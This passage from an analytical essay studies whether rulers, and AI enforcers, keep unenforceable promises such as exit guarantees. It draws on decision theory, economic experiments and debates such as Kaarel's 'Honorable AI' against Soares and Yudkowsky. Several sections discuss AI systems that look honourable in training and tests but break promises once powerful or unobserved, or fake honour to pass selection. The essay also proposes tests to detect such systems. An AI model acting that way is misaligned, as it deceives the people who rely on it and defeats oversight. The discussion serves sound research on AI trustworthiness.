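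The third theorem makes more realistic assumptions about the agent's self-knowledge. The agent knows that its later decisions will follow the same rule, but doesn't have to know what they will be. But each self-modification may change only one response and may not set off further modifications. The agent must also be able to estimate how good its later choice will be, and this estimate must be at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches.

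The theorems would give a community only limited reassurance, even if their assumptions held. They show that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change its rule, but it might be indifferent between changing and keeping it. And an updateless ruler that never changes its rule may still break its promises to communities that can't read it.

The fairness assumption also fails in some cases that matter for exit guarantees. Suppose the community can't read the ruler's reasoning but can recognise a real binding device. It will then trust a ruler that installs the device more than one that would behave the same way without it. Two rulers that outwardly treat departing communities the same way get different payoffs, so the theorems no longer apply, and an updateless ruler has a reason to bind itself. This is good for the community, but its protection now comes from the device.

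The theorems also cover only changes that the agent might choose to make to itself. An AI enforcer with no reason to change its decision rule could still lose that rule if the ruler retrained the system before the community left.

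## Keeping promises for their own sake

Gauthier, McClennen and the defenders of updateless reasoning all try to show that a ruler who cares only about the payoffs in the table should still let the community go. A simpler possibility is that the ruler also cares about keeping promises. An agent practises intrinsic promise-keeping if it keeps a promise because it values keeping it, not for what keeping it brings. Such an agent can choose as a straightforward maximizer does, and differs only in counting a broken promise as a bad result.

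This makes it easy to explain why the ruler should keep its word on the day of departure. The ruler disliked breaking promises before the community invested and still dislikes it afterwards, so its current preference answers Parfit's question of why anyone should remain faithful "now". McClennen set such agents aside because they require no new theory of rational choice. The harder questions are how strong the ruler's preference is, where it would come from, and whether the community could find out about it.

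### What a broken promise has to cost

Let c be how much worse the ruler considers an outcome if it broke the exit guarantee to get it, in the units of the exit game. Seizure is then worth 6 − c to the ruler, and letting the community go is worth 4, so the ruler keeps its word if c is more than 2. If the community has grown so rich that seizure would bring 102, c must be more than 98. This loss works like an external penalty, except that nobody has to impose it and the ruler can't avoid it by being strong.

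The community does not know c. Suppose it believes that c is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across rulers. When seizure would gain the ruler 2, there is an 80 per cent chance that c is large enough to deter it, so the community should invest. When the gain is more than 5, the chance is less than half. A community that relies on its ruler's conscience therefore has a reason to stay fairly poor, or to leave before it has accumulated much.

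The community could also ask for more promises. Suppose the ruler's loss from breaking a promise, c, is 3 and seizing everything would gain it 20. The ruler would break a single promise to the whole community, because 20 exceeds 3. But suppose it promises each of ten families that the family may leave, and feels each breach separately. Robbing any one family would then gain the ruler 2 and lose it 3, so it keeps every promise. This depends on the ruler's psychology, because a ruler that has robbed one family may find it easier to rob the next.

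A ruler might instead mind breaking a promise in proportion to the harm it does. In the exit game, the ruler gains 2 by seizing and the community loses 4. If that ratio holds as the community grows, a ruler that gives the community's losses more than half the weight it gives its own gains will never seize, however large the prize. But such a ruler cares at least partly about the community's welfare, and it might also refrain from robbing people to whom it had promised nothing.

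### A price or an absolute rule

The ruler might follow an absolute rule against breaking promises, which no gain can outweigh, instead of attaching a finite cost c to breaking them. The value of the community's property would then no longer affect whether the ruler keeps a promise, which removes the main weakness of a finite c. Taken literally, though, the rule would also forbid any act with the slightest risk of breaking a promise. The ruler could not send out a tax collector who might conceivably rob a family that was about to leave. A workable rule would have to forbid only acts that the ruler knows, or is nearly sure, would break a promise. It would also need a way to handle conflicting promises.

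Ambiguous wording causes trouble for both kinds of ruler. Suppose the guarantee covers the community's "property", and the ruler thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this includes tools bought with the ruler's loans. Keeping the tools would gain the ruler 2. If breaking a promise has a finite cost c for the ruler, it expects to lose 0.3c by keeping them, so it gives them up only if c is more than about 6.7. An absolute rule does not settle the question. If it forbids every possible breach, anyone who can invent a reading of the promise can claim the ruler's goods. If it forbids only clear breaches, the ruler can take whatever the wording leaves in doubt, and will look hard for doubts when the prize is large.

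Philosophers disagree about whether promises made under duress bind. In *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, Liberman (2015) discusses a traveller who promises at gunpoint to send a highwayman $100 the next day, and argues that the traveller owes nothing because people take on promissory obligations by free choice and he had no such choice. Margaret Gilbert answers that a promise has to be intentional but need not be free in any stronger sense, and a frightened man can still intend what he says. Adam Smith thought that breaking even such a promise brings some dishonour.

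This disagreement matters to communities because they sometimes have to press a ruler hard to get a guarantee. If they win it by a general strike, a ruler that shares Liberman's view may later say that it never really promised. A ruler that shares Smith's view would feel a smaller c, though perhaps one large enough to protect a poor community. An absolute rule that covered coerced promises would protect everyone, but it would also encourage people to extort promises from the ruler.

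Liberman treats the case differently if the threat came from someone else. Suppose a foreign power forced the ruler to grant the guarantee without the community's knowledge. On Liberman's view, the ruler still has no promissory obligation, but it owes the community some consideration for having led it to rely on the guarantee. A timely warning could satisfy this duty. A warning would be enough if the community had not yet invested, but one on the day of departure would be almost worthless.

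Keeping a promise can also harm other people. Suppose the community wants to take its grain with it during a famine, and those who stay behind would starve. A ruler that must always keep its promises lets the grain go. A ruler with a finite penalty c for breaking a promise weighs c against the deaths, if it cares about them, and probably keeps the grain. Seana Shiffrin and Gary Watson hold that a promise to do something immoral creates no obligation, so on their view the ruler would owe the community nothing under the promise.

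Liberman disagrees. She thinks that such a promise does bind, although weightier duties can override it, and that whoever breaks it owes an apology or some other repair. Her view suits the community better, because the ruler would have to pay for the grain later. It also suits a ruler that genuinely cares about its promises, since such a ruler would look for ways to make up for breaking one. If a ruler took the grain and felt relieved to be free of its promise, the community would have good reason to doubt that the ruler had ever cared much about its promises.

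### Emotions that bind

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) explains how a preference for keeping promises could benefit people who have it, even though they pass up gains that others take. He starts with blushing, which may give away a lie and embarrass the liar. Being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage in dealings that need trust. In Frank's model, people's tastes develop, rather than being fixed in advance, because they help people bind themselves to acts that will later look unattractive. The resulting tastes are very different from those that economists usually assume.

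Frank extended the argument to other emotions in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. According to Collins's summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt holds people back when cool calculation would lead them to cheat, and anger drives them to punish a cheat when such calculation would show more loss than gain. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* stresses that Frank separates immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. A person who feels guilt is honest without calculating the benefit, and can benefit from honesty for that reason.

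Guilt also requires little sacrifice. The sophisticated ruler in McClennen's comparison gave up 1 unit for a binding device, but a ruler whose guilt is strong enough to stop it from seizing property never suffers that guilt. It suffers guilt only if its conscience is too weak for the temptation. For example, if c is 3 and the ruler can gain 100, it seizes the property and feels guilty.

The exit game suggests a limit to how common such rulers could become. Suppose a community can find out for certain whether a ruler has a conscience, but checking lowers its payoff by 0.2. If fewer than one ruler in ten has a conscience, checking isn't worthwhile and communities don't invest, so honest rulers gain nothing from their honesty. If more than nine in ten have one, communities trust everybody without checking, and a fraud gets 6 where an honest ruler gets 4. Between those two shares, communities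 check, and honest rulers get 4 while frauds get 2. If rulers tend to copy whatever succeeds, and more than one in ten are already honest, the share of frauds will settle at about one in ten.

*Emotions as strategic signals*, a 2004 critique of Frank, argues that emotions can work as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, so each needs only to be confident that the other will. The objection is partly about how to describe the situation. If guilt lowers a ruler's payoff from seizure by more than 2, the ruler no longer prefers seizure, so it is not resisting the temptation in the original game. Its emotions then serve only to let the community know which game the two are playing.

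Emotions may be a weak way to secure an exit guarantee. Frank's blush is useful because people cannot control it, but a ruler who issues decrees from a distant palace does not have to face anyone. A ruler with strong human emotions may also feel bound by its promise to let people leave but insulted by those who do, and the anger that makes its threats of punishment credible could be turned against them.

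### Choosing to care

The tastes Frank describes develop over time, through upbringing or natural selection. MacIntosh thinks a rational agent can get the same result by changing its own preferences. He develops this proposal, which he had made in reply to Gauthier, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. On his view, an agent should always act on its current desires. But when it would gain by being able to commit itself to an act those desires oppose, it should first replace them with desires that favour the act.

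Suppose a pill would give the ruler a c of 5. Before the community invests, a ruler that cares only about the payoffs should take the pill if the community can see it do so, because that raises its payoff from 2 to 4. On the day of departure, the ruler values letting the community go at 4 and seizing the property at 1. If someone then offered it an antidote, it would refuse, because it knows that it would seize the property after taking the antidote, and it now values that outcome at only 1.

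This avoids MacIntosh's own objection to Gauthier, because after its desires change, the agent no longer has the old ones that would give it a reason to change back. MacIntosh allows the agent to go back on a commitment only if it discovers that the commitment could never have influenced the other side, or if a further change would better serve its new values.

MacIntosh also argues against theories that forbid such changes in an agent's aims. Under most theories, an agent should do whatever advances its aims and should never intend an act that would set them back. But an agent can always imagine some step, such as visiting a hypnotist, that would give it a useful intention of the forbidden kind. Such a theory then contradicts itself, because it requires the visit as useful but forbids it for the intention it produces. MacIntosh concludes that a consistent theory must let the aims change.

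The pill does not exist, and MacIntosh does not think a fully rational agent would need it. He says the agent's desires would change by themselves whenever the change would serve the old desires, just as beliefs respond to evidence. This is the least convincing part of the proposal. Evidence bears on whether a belief is true, whereas the usefulness of caring about promises seems to be a reason to wish that one cared. MacIntosh replies that people think they need technology only because they doubt that the change is rationally required. That is correct, but it will not help a ruler who accepts the argument and still wants the property.

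A ruler that changed its desires for the reasons MacIntosh gives would also be less reassuring than one that cared about its word. Like an updateless ruler, it would keep its word only to communities that could tell whether it would. MacIntosh applies the same reasoning to threats. If threatening would-be leavers benefited the ruler, it should come to want to punish them, and it would then carry out the threat as willingly as it would keep a promise. A ruler that acquired its conscience from its parents, without asking what use it was, might keep its promises even to people who could not tell whether it would.

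### Could an AI be honourable?

Two discussions of AI depend on whether a machine could have this kind of unconditional conscience. In the essay *Honorable AI*, Kaarel imagines that people somehow produce an AI of about human ability that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. They offer to set it free and let it grow more capable if it promises to prevent anyone else from building such systems for a thousand years and then to leave humanity half the universe. Nobody could punish the AI once it was free, so it is in the ruler's position and the humans are in the community's.

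Kaarel thinks two traits would be enough. The AI never lies, and it can turn itself into an agent that will do a particular thing and tell whether it has succeeded. When the humans offer a deal, it must truthfully answer yes or no. It prefers the deal to nothing, so it commits itself and says yes. The AI therefore needs to value honesty for its own sake, and that honesty gives it a reason to make the commitment real. This AI would change itself to avoid lying, whereas MacIntosh's ruler does so because others can read it.

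Kaarel claims that these traits are natural, meaning they would appear among thinking creatures far more often than human values would. He supposes that one planet in a hundred with creatures of human ability has creatures at least as honourable as people are, and that at least a hundred living people would keep such a promise to aliens. The chance that a random creature would keep one is then about one in ten billion. This guess is a small number, but Kaarel argues that the chance of a random creature having human values is even smaller. People who wanted an honourable AI could then generate a great many candidates and search among them for one.

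The search would need an extremely accurate test. If one candidate in ten billion is honourable, and the test wrongly passes one in a million of the others, it will pass about 10,000 frauds for every honourable candidate. Kaarel accepts that the plan starts to work only when fewer frauds than honourable candidates pass. The essay suggests reading what candidates write about problems like Parfit's hitchhiker and checking their record of keeping promises. Candidates who know that someone outside is looking for honourable minds will have a reason to pretend to be honourable, so ideally they would not know that an outside world exists.

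Kaarel also sees that the deal resembles a promise under duress. The humans would make the offer to a copy of the AI, and might delete the copy if it refused. Some honourable agents might think it acceptable to lie to people who put them in that position. Kaarel answers that the terms are fair, and that the AI should judge offers by the policy it would want to be known for. An agent that kept every promise could be kidnapped and made to promise criminals half its income for ever, so a sensible agent would turn down unfair demands and accept fair offers.

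In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky consider much the same bargain and reject it. They do not mention Kaarel's essay, but in effect they reply to its main claims. Their explanation of human honour is close to Frank's. Keeping promises helped our ancestors by earning them a good reputation, but natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than people who were honest only when their reputation was at stake. Soares and Yudkowsky see this as an accident of human evolution, and doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI system's internal numbers during training, would take the same shortcut.

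They add that human honour isn't very reliable, because people cooperate out of many overlapping values, not just a wish to keep every promise. Nearly every known culture has promises, but the practice of keeping them to strangers and foreigners is less widespread. This should worry a community with an exit guarantee, because leaving makes its members foreigners just when the promise falls due.

Training might still produce an AI that talks and behaves like an honourable person. Soares and Yudkowsky expect such a system to keep some deals while it is weak, because its human-like mask still controls much of its behaviour. They expect the mask to fail as the system becomes much more intelligent than people. The system would then be like an adult considering a promise made at the age of four. If some concern for promises did survive, they think it would probably be distorted, and the AI could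 satisfy it without benefiting people.

Soares and Yudkowsky's last objection would hold even if the AI could bind itself. People could not tell an AI that had really bound itself from one that was lying or mistaken about its future self. They compare the humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that it runs, and the seller's promises don't help. They think the most likely kind of AI resembles a dealer who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else.

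### Where the two sides disagree

Kaarel's view of training is closer to Soares and Yudkowsky's than it looks. Kaarel expects that AIs trained to look honourable on a set of tests would overwhelmingly fail to behave honourably when it mattered. The estimate of one in ten billion is for creatures that evolved on other planets, and Kaarel says the chance could be vastly lower for an AI that learned by practising mathematics and engineering. Kaarel also thinks no company could carry out the plan while racing its competitors. So someone could accept most of what Soares and Yudkowsky say about AI systems as companies now build them and still accept the essay's claim about what centuries of careful work might achieve.

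People disagree about whether honour towards those who can't check it is a stable trait or a human peculiarity. A commenter on the essay sides with Soares and Yudkowsky, arguing that it is more natural to be honest only with minds that can detect dishonesty. Kaarel replies that an agent gains by letting it be known that it will deal honourably even with those who can't read its mind, because they will then bring it offers. The agent could announce this falsely, but a group whose members lie about their own policies can't think or plan together. This reply works best for an agent that lives among equals and talks to them openly. It would not apply to a ruler or an AI that could be candid with its own kind and deceive everyone else, as Kaarel partly concedes.

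They also disagree about the AI's self-improvement. Kaarel thinks that an agent improving itself carefully has a far easier task than people trying to build a trustworthy mind from nothing. Kaarel also thinks that the AI might keep its promise without becoming much more intelligent, and could even promise not to become much more intelligent. Soares and Yudkowsky are concerned with an AI that does become superintelligent, which they regard as a different agent. The commenter's own history gives their view some support. In the past decade, the commenter went back on one large commitment after coming to a different understanding of what commitments are for, and still thinks that was right.

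Soares and Yudkowsky differ from Kaarel on detection only in degree. They accept that the bargain could work if people could look at a young AI and work out how its mature successor would choose. Kaarel thinks people might learn to do this if they had about a century to study each civilisation. Even among humans, whom we understand far better, Kaarel could not name anyone who was more than 90 per cent likely to make the promise to aliens and keep it.

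Some of this can be tested. Researchers could offer an AI system larger and larger gains for breaking a promise that nobody seems able to enforce. The gain at which it breaks the promise would give a rough measure of c, while a refusal at every level would suggest that it follows something like an absolute rule. Another commenter on the essay proposes testing whether AIs that behave well in ordinary situations, and sincerely say they would behave well in strange ones, do behave well in strange ones. Researchers can run the same system thousands of times from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person. They could also train some systems to break promises secretly and test whether inspectors can identify them.

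Good results would not settle the question, because Soares and Yudkowsky already expect weak systems to keep some deals. Following one trained disposition through a series of increasingly capable versions would be more informative. If promise-keeping held up at each step, especially towards people who could not check, their view would become harder to maintain, though the step to superintelligence would remain untested. If promise-keeping faded as the systems got better at noticing when a broken promise would go undetected, that would count heavily against Kaarel's hope.

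An AI enforcer may not need to be superintelligent to replace a ruler's soldiers. Soares and Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with a system that is not superintelligent honouring an exit guarantee for a time. But the ruler may have replaced that system with a more capable one by the time the community leaves.

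## Experiments with people who promise without enforcement

Both sides in the dispute over honourable AI accept that people sometimes keep promises to strangers who cannot punish them for cheating. Economists have studied how often people do this, why they do it, and whether others can predict who will. Most of their subjects are students playing for a few dollars, but television game shows provide similar evidence with much larger prizes.

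### Keeping a promise that nobody enforces

Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006) reports an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that used a game much like the exit game. One player, the investor, could refuse to deal, in which case both players got $5. If the investor dealt, the other player, the trustee, could either take $14 and leave the investor nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the investor $12 unless it came up 1. An investor who got nothing could not tell whether the trustee had taken the $14 or rolled a 1. In some sessions the trustee could first send the investor a nonbinding written message.

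With messages, 28 of 42 trustees (67 per cent) chose to share, compared with 20 of 45 (44 per cent) without them. The proportion of investors who trusted them also rose, from 56 to 74 per cent. Charness and Dufwenberg then made trust less attractive by raising the payoff for refusing it to $7, and sharing still rose from 25 to 49 per cent when trustees could write. When only the investor could write, trustees shared no more than they did without messages. A community may therefore achieve little by telling a ruler how much it hopes to leave safely, unless the ruler promises something in reply.

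Of the 48 trustees who promised to share, 38 (79 per cent) did so, compared with 14 of the 43 who promised nothing. Part of that gap must reflect who chooses to promise, since someone who already means to take the $14 may prefer not to lie about it. Comparing sessions with and without messages avoids this problem, and in that comparison, being able to write a message raised sharing by more than 20 percentage points.

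The trustees might have worried about what the experimenters would think of them. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure designed to remove this concern, which brings the trustees closer to the position of a ruler who answers to nobody. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results.

Their choice was easier than a ruler's in one respect, because they decided what to do before they knew whether the investor had trusted them. They were choosing a policy, without the temptation of money they already held. But in two later experiments, in Jena and Rome, people decided only when the time came to act, and still kept their promises 73 and 74 per cent of the time. If rulers behaved like these students, investing in the exit game would be worth about 3 to the community, compared with the 2 it gets otherwise.

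### Loyalty to one's word or fear of disappointing others

Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that trustees share to avoid the guilt of letting the investor down. Let τ be the chance of sharing that, in the trustee's estimate, the investor is counting on. Sharing gives the investor $10 on average, so a trustee who takes everything disappoints the investor by 10τ. If γ measures the trustee's sensitivity to guilt, taking everything is worth

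14 − 10γτ.

The trustee shares if this is less than 10, which requires γτ to be more than 0.4. A trustee with a γ of 0.6 shares if τ is 0.8 but not if it is 0.5. A promise can therefore make the trustee more likely to share, because it raises the investor's hopes and so makes cheating feel worse.

The trustees' guesses fit this account. In the $5 version with messages, trustees who shared guessed on average that investors put the chance of sharing at 73 per cent, while those who kept everything guessed 45 per cent. But people who mean to share may assume that others expect it of them. They may also dislike breaking their word whatever anyone expects, as an intrinsic promise-keeper does.

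Vanberg (2008) separated these motives with an experiment in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange short messages in pairs. The computer then made one of each pair a dictator, who could take €14 and leave the other nothing, or take €10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of €12. The recipient had no move, so the dictator held as much power over the outcome as a ruler on the day of departure. In 79 per cent of cases, people had promised to share if the choice fell to them.

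After the pairs exchanged messages, the computer gave half of the dictators a new recipient from another pair. The dictators knew this and could read the messages that the new recipient had received. The recipients did not know about the switch, so someone who had received a promise expected just as much from a stranger as from the person who had made it. The dictators' guesses about their recipients' expectations show that they understood this.

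Dictators who had promised to share did so 73 per cent of the time when they were paired with the person they had promised. They shared only 54 per cent of the time with a new recipient who held somebody else's promise, and 52 per cent of the time with one who held none. If they had only wanted to avoid disappointing people, they should have shared as often with a recipient who held somebody else's promise as with one who held their own. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own word. This is good evidence for intrinsic promise-keeping, although the effect was moderate. More than half of the dictators shared with recipients they had promised nothing, so the promise changed the behaviour of roughly one in five.

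Expectations may still matter once someone has made a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, tested this with 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. After the trustee had sent a message and the investor had accepted, one of two random devices determined whether the trustee could pay. One device made payment possible five times in six, and the other one time in six. Both players learned which device was in use, but only the trustee learned whether payment was possible. Two trustees who could both pay might therefore face investors with very different expectations.

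Trustees who had promised gave an average of $7.08 out of a possible $12 when the investor had reason to be hopeful, and $6.48 when the investor did not. Trustees who had promised nothing showed no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer infer that people mind disappointing expectations that their own promise supports. The effect is small, at $0.60. The gap between trustees who promised and those who did not was $2.16, though that gap also reflects the kind of people who make promises.

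Even a small effect of this kind gives a ruler a way to feel less guilt at breaking the guarantee. In the years before the departure, it could keep warning that hard times might make the guarantee difficult to honour. The community has an interest in keeping that guilt strong, so it should keep reminding the ruler what it expects.

### When somebody else made the promise

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, combined Vanberg's swap with Charness and Dufwenberg's game. They tested 226 students in Rome, for stakes of a few euros, and got nearly the opposite result. Trustees who had made a promise kept it 74 per cent of the time. When the computer gave them a new investor, they shared 70 per cent of the time if that investor had received a promise from someone else, and 59 per cent if the investor had received none. The difference between 74 and 70 per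 cent is not statistically significant, so loyalty to one's own word seems to have added nothing to the wish not to disappoint the investor.

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of promise. In Jena, either player might have become the dictator and the two could exchange promises, so they may have felt that they had made an agreement. In Rome, one player gave a promise and the other could not reply. The researchers had earlier obtained Vanberg's result in a game close to his, which supports their explanation, but they accept that cultural differences between the two groups of students might also be responsible.

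A ruler can decree an exit guarantee or give it in a settlement in which the community promises yearly dues in return. If Di Bartolomeo and colleagues are right, the ruler would feel more bound by its word in a settlement. Ederer and Stremitzer note that Charness and Dufwenberg later found only small effects when trustees had to use ready-made messages instead of writing their own, so a formula copied from an old charter may do little to make a ruler feel bound.

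The swaps are most useful for thinking about a ruler's successor, who also faces people who received a promise from someone else. The table shows how often people shared in each situation.

| Situation of the person deciding | Jena | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Made a promise to this partner | 73% | 74% |
| Made a promise to someone else; new partner holds a promise | 54% | 70% |
| Made a promise to someone else; new partner holds none | 52% | 59% |
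| Made no promise; new partner holds a promise | 54% | 31% |
| Made no promise; new partner holds none | 56% | 39% |

The last two rows correspond to a successor who has never promised anything. Such people did not share more in either city when their new partner held a promise. They shared slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. At the Rome rates, a founder keeps the guarantee 74 per cent of the time and a successor 31 per cent. A community should then invest only if the founder has at least a 44 per cent chance of still ruling when it leaves.

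People in both cities mostly kept promises that they had made themselves to the person they were dealing with, which is an argument for having each successor repeat the guarantee in its own name. But the students had chosen whether to promise. Those in Rome who made no promise were less generous in every situation, and may have been less trustworthy from the start. A reluctant successor who recites the guarantee at a coronation might still behave like the students who made no promise.

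The experiments also leave out a tie to the original promiser that might help the community. The students shared nothing with the strangers whose promises they took over, but a successor inherits the founder's office and perhaps some of the benefits of the guarantee. Unlike the students in Jena and Rome, such a successor has a reason, under McClennen's account of practices, to honour the founder's word.

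The Jena results also bear on McClennen's resolute agent. Students who had promised did not share with new recipients more often than those who had promised nothing, as they would have if they had adopted a general plan to share and stuck to it. Their plan may have covered only the person they had promised, or they may have dropped it once that person was gone. A ruler with the same psychology might feel bound to the people who first received the guarantee but much less bound to their grandchildren. In Rome, trustees who had promised did share more with new investors, but the experiment cannot show whether they were resolute or simply more generous.

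### Larger prizes

In all these experiments, people gained about four dollars or euros at most by breaking a promise. Contestants on television shows have faced similar choices with much larger sums. *Split or Steal?* (Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied 574 finalists on the British show *Golden Balls*. Two finalists talk and then secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that one takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The jackpot averaged £13,416, and about a fifth of finalists played for more than the median annual salary.

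Overall, 53 per cent of finalists chose to split. The rate fell as jackpots rose towards the median of £4,300, then levelled off at about 45 per cent. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) reports that contestants on the American show *Friend or Foe* cooperated almost half the time, whether the stakes were $200 or over $10,000.

If each person had a fixed aversion to cheating, cooperation should have kept falling as the prizes grew. Cooperation levelled off instead, which suggests that many people either follow a nearly absolute rule or mind cheating more when it does more harm, and either tendency would help a rich community.

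Some of this cooperation had little to do with promises, since only 53 per cent of the British finalists explicitly promised to split. *Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) reports that 40 per cent of players on a Dutch show with the same payoffs volunteered a promise, and that these players were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than the rest. When the presenter asked players what they intended, their promises did not predict whether they would cooperate. Belot and colleagues conclude that people do not want to volunteer lies but may have few scruples about lying when asked. This casts further doubt on a guarantee that a ruler gives only on demand.

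The shows still have some external enforcement, because a contestant who promises to split and then steals does so in front of friends, employers and a national audience. A contestant who expects the other to steal also loses nothing by splitting, and looks generous. A ruler, by contrast, always gives up the property when it lets a community go.

Van den Assem and colleagues also found that finalists were significantly less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted to remove them from the show. This fits the worry that a ruler may feel insulted by people who choose to leave.

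It is hard to say whether rulers would keep their promises more or less often than students and contestants. Age might help, because older men on *Golden Balls* cooperated more, by over a percentage point per year of age, and from the age of 46 men were more likely to split than women. But rulers have usually beaten many rivals to reach power, and keeping every promise may not be the best way to do that. They also make decisions with advisers. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues mention *Teams promise but do not deliver*, in which Nielsen and colleagues compare individuals with two-person teams.

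The students also didn't have to keep their promises for years. Vanberg's subjects played eight rounds in a single session, and he estimated that the chance a dictator would share fell by about two percentage points with each round. That decline shouldn't be projected over decades, but these experiments offer no evidence that a willingness to keep promises lasts. The stakes were also far smaller than a ruler's, who might gain a province by breaking a promise. The largest jackpot on *Golden Balls* was £100,150, which one contestant won by choosing to steal.

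### Telling who will keep a promise

In the exit game, promise-keepers do better than cheats only if communities trust them more than twice as often. The same translucency formula gives a threshold for each of these games. In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, the threshold is (14 − 5)/(10 − 5), or 1.8, when refusing pays $5, and (14 − 7)/(10 − 7), or about 2.3, when refusing pays $7. For the British and Dutch shows it is 2, because a cheat gets the whole jackpot from a cooperative partner, a cooperator gets half, and neither gets anything from a partner who steals.

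The published results show how often others cooperated with cooperators and with cheats. The first two rows come from sessions in which trustees could send messages.

| Game | Cooperators who met with cooperation | Cheats who met with cooperation | Ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, $5 for refusing | 75% | 71% | 1.05 | 1.8 |
| Trust game, $7 for refusing | 63% | 32% | 1.95 | 2.3 |
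| British show | 58% | 47% | 1.25 | 2 |
| Dutch show | 44% | 42% | 1.05 | 2 |

None of the ratios reaches its threshold. In the $5 trust game, a trustee willing to share could expect $8.75, while one unwilling to share could expect $11.43. The two trust games combined give a ratio of 1.5 with messages and about 1.1 without, so messages seem to have helped investors a little. The samples are small, and in the $7 game the ratio would have passed the threshold if investors had made a few decisions differently.

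The game-show ratios are a poor measure of detection, because a contestant who spots a cooperator has a reason to steal from them. Van den Assem and colleagues found that a promise to split strongly predicted splitting, but contestants were no more likely to split with opponents who seemed likely to cooperate. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2006), in *A Public Dilemma*, likewise found that Dutch players' choices were unrelated to whether their opponent had made a promise.

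Observers with no share in the jackpot give a cleaner test. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, showed episodes of the Dutch show to 169 people, mostly students, and paid them for accurate predictions. On average, the observers put the chance of cooperation only 7 percentage points higher for players who went on to cooperate than for those who did not. If a community's trust showed the same 7-point gap, it would trust honest rulers twice as often as dishonest ones only if it trusted them 14 and 7 per cent of the time, respectively. At 50 and 43 per cent, the ratio would be less than 1.2.

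Earlier experiments had seemed more encouraging. In 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan let people talk before playing a prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict each other's choices. According to Belot and colleagues, these predictions were 11 percentage points more accurate than chance, and those in a 2002 study by Brosig were 8 points more accurate. But Belot and colleagues object to how both studies define chance. If 70 per cent of people cooperate and observers predict cooperation at random 70 per cent of the time, they will be right 58 per cent of the time. Observers who beat this by 11 points are right 69 per cent of the time, but they would be right 70 per cent of the time if they predicted that everybody would cooperate. By this standard, neither study shows that people can pick out cooperators.

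An exit guarantee, though, also depends on how much more often observers trust cooperators than cheats. In the same example, the observers who are right 69 per cent of the time expect cooperation from about 78 per cent of cooperators and 52 per cent of cheats, a ratio of 1.5. If they trusted everybody, they would make slightly fewer mistakes, but the ratio would fall to 1 and nobody would gain by being honest. A community that tries to minimize mistakes in its own dealings may therefore weaken the reward for honesty among rulers in general.

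Psychologists who study lie detection report similar limits. Belot and colleagues cite a review by Vrij, who found that untrained people classify statements correctly about 54 per cent of the time. If they judge truths and lies equally well, they believe honest people 54 per cent of the time and liars 46 per cent, a ratio just under 1.2. The exit game requires an accuracy of two thirds. Federal officers and secret service agents do better than untrained people, so a community might benefit from hiring experienced interrogators if the ruler agreed to be questioned.

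A community could also pay less attention to the ruler's manner and more to whether the ruler volunteered the promise. In the trust game, 73 per cent of the trustees who shared had promised to, compared with 26 per cent of those who did not share. An investor who trusted only those who promised would therefore have trusted sharers about 2.8 times as often as non-sharers. The figures for volunteered promises on the Dutch show imply a ratio of more than 3. The observers raised their estimates when a player volunteered a promise, but by less than they should have.

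Volunteered promises are informative because most people who intend to cheat don't make them. But any ruler that wants investment will announce an exit guarantee, so the announcement is little evidence of what the ruler intends. The exact wording may still help a community judge. *Malleable Lies*, a study of a high-stakes television game, reports that players who made conditional or implied statements were less likely to cooperate. It suggests that people who dislike lying but plan to cheat prefer words that they can later interpret as true. "I will let you leave with everything you own" should therefore reassure a community more than "I see no reason why anyone should be kept here".

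Surprise may also help. When the Dutch presenter unexpectedly asked players about their intentions, they always said they would share. Belot and colleagues found that observers could to some extent tell which of these answers were true, but not which volunteered promises were. A community might learn more by asking the ruler an unexpected question in person than by listening to a prepared speech. It would have to ask before it invested, and a ruler that expected the question could rehearse the answer.

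## Experiments on whether language models do what they announce

Students and game-show contestants often keep promises that nobody enforces, but an AI enforcer would not be a person. The closest systems researchers can test are large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers have had these models play games that include a stage for making promises. Others have asked them about the decision problems that motivate updateless reasoning.

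### Announcements chosen by the experimenters

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models in six games, each played once in a group of three, four or five. The prompt told the model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its private choice. Breaking the announcement carried no penalty.

Three of the games offer two choices. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses $5 unless somebody gives up the chance to gain $1. In the Diner's Dilemma, each player orders a cheap or an expensive dish, and the players split the bill equally. In El Farol Bar, players choose whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go. In the other three games, players pick a number from 0 to 5: fish to take from a shared lake (Tragedy of the Commons), tokens to put into a common pool (Public Goods), or effort to spend on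 a project whose reward depends on whoever works least (Weakest Link).

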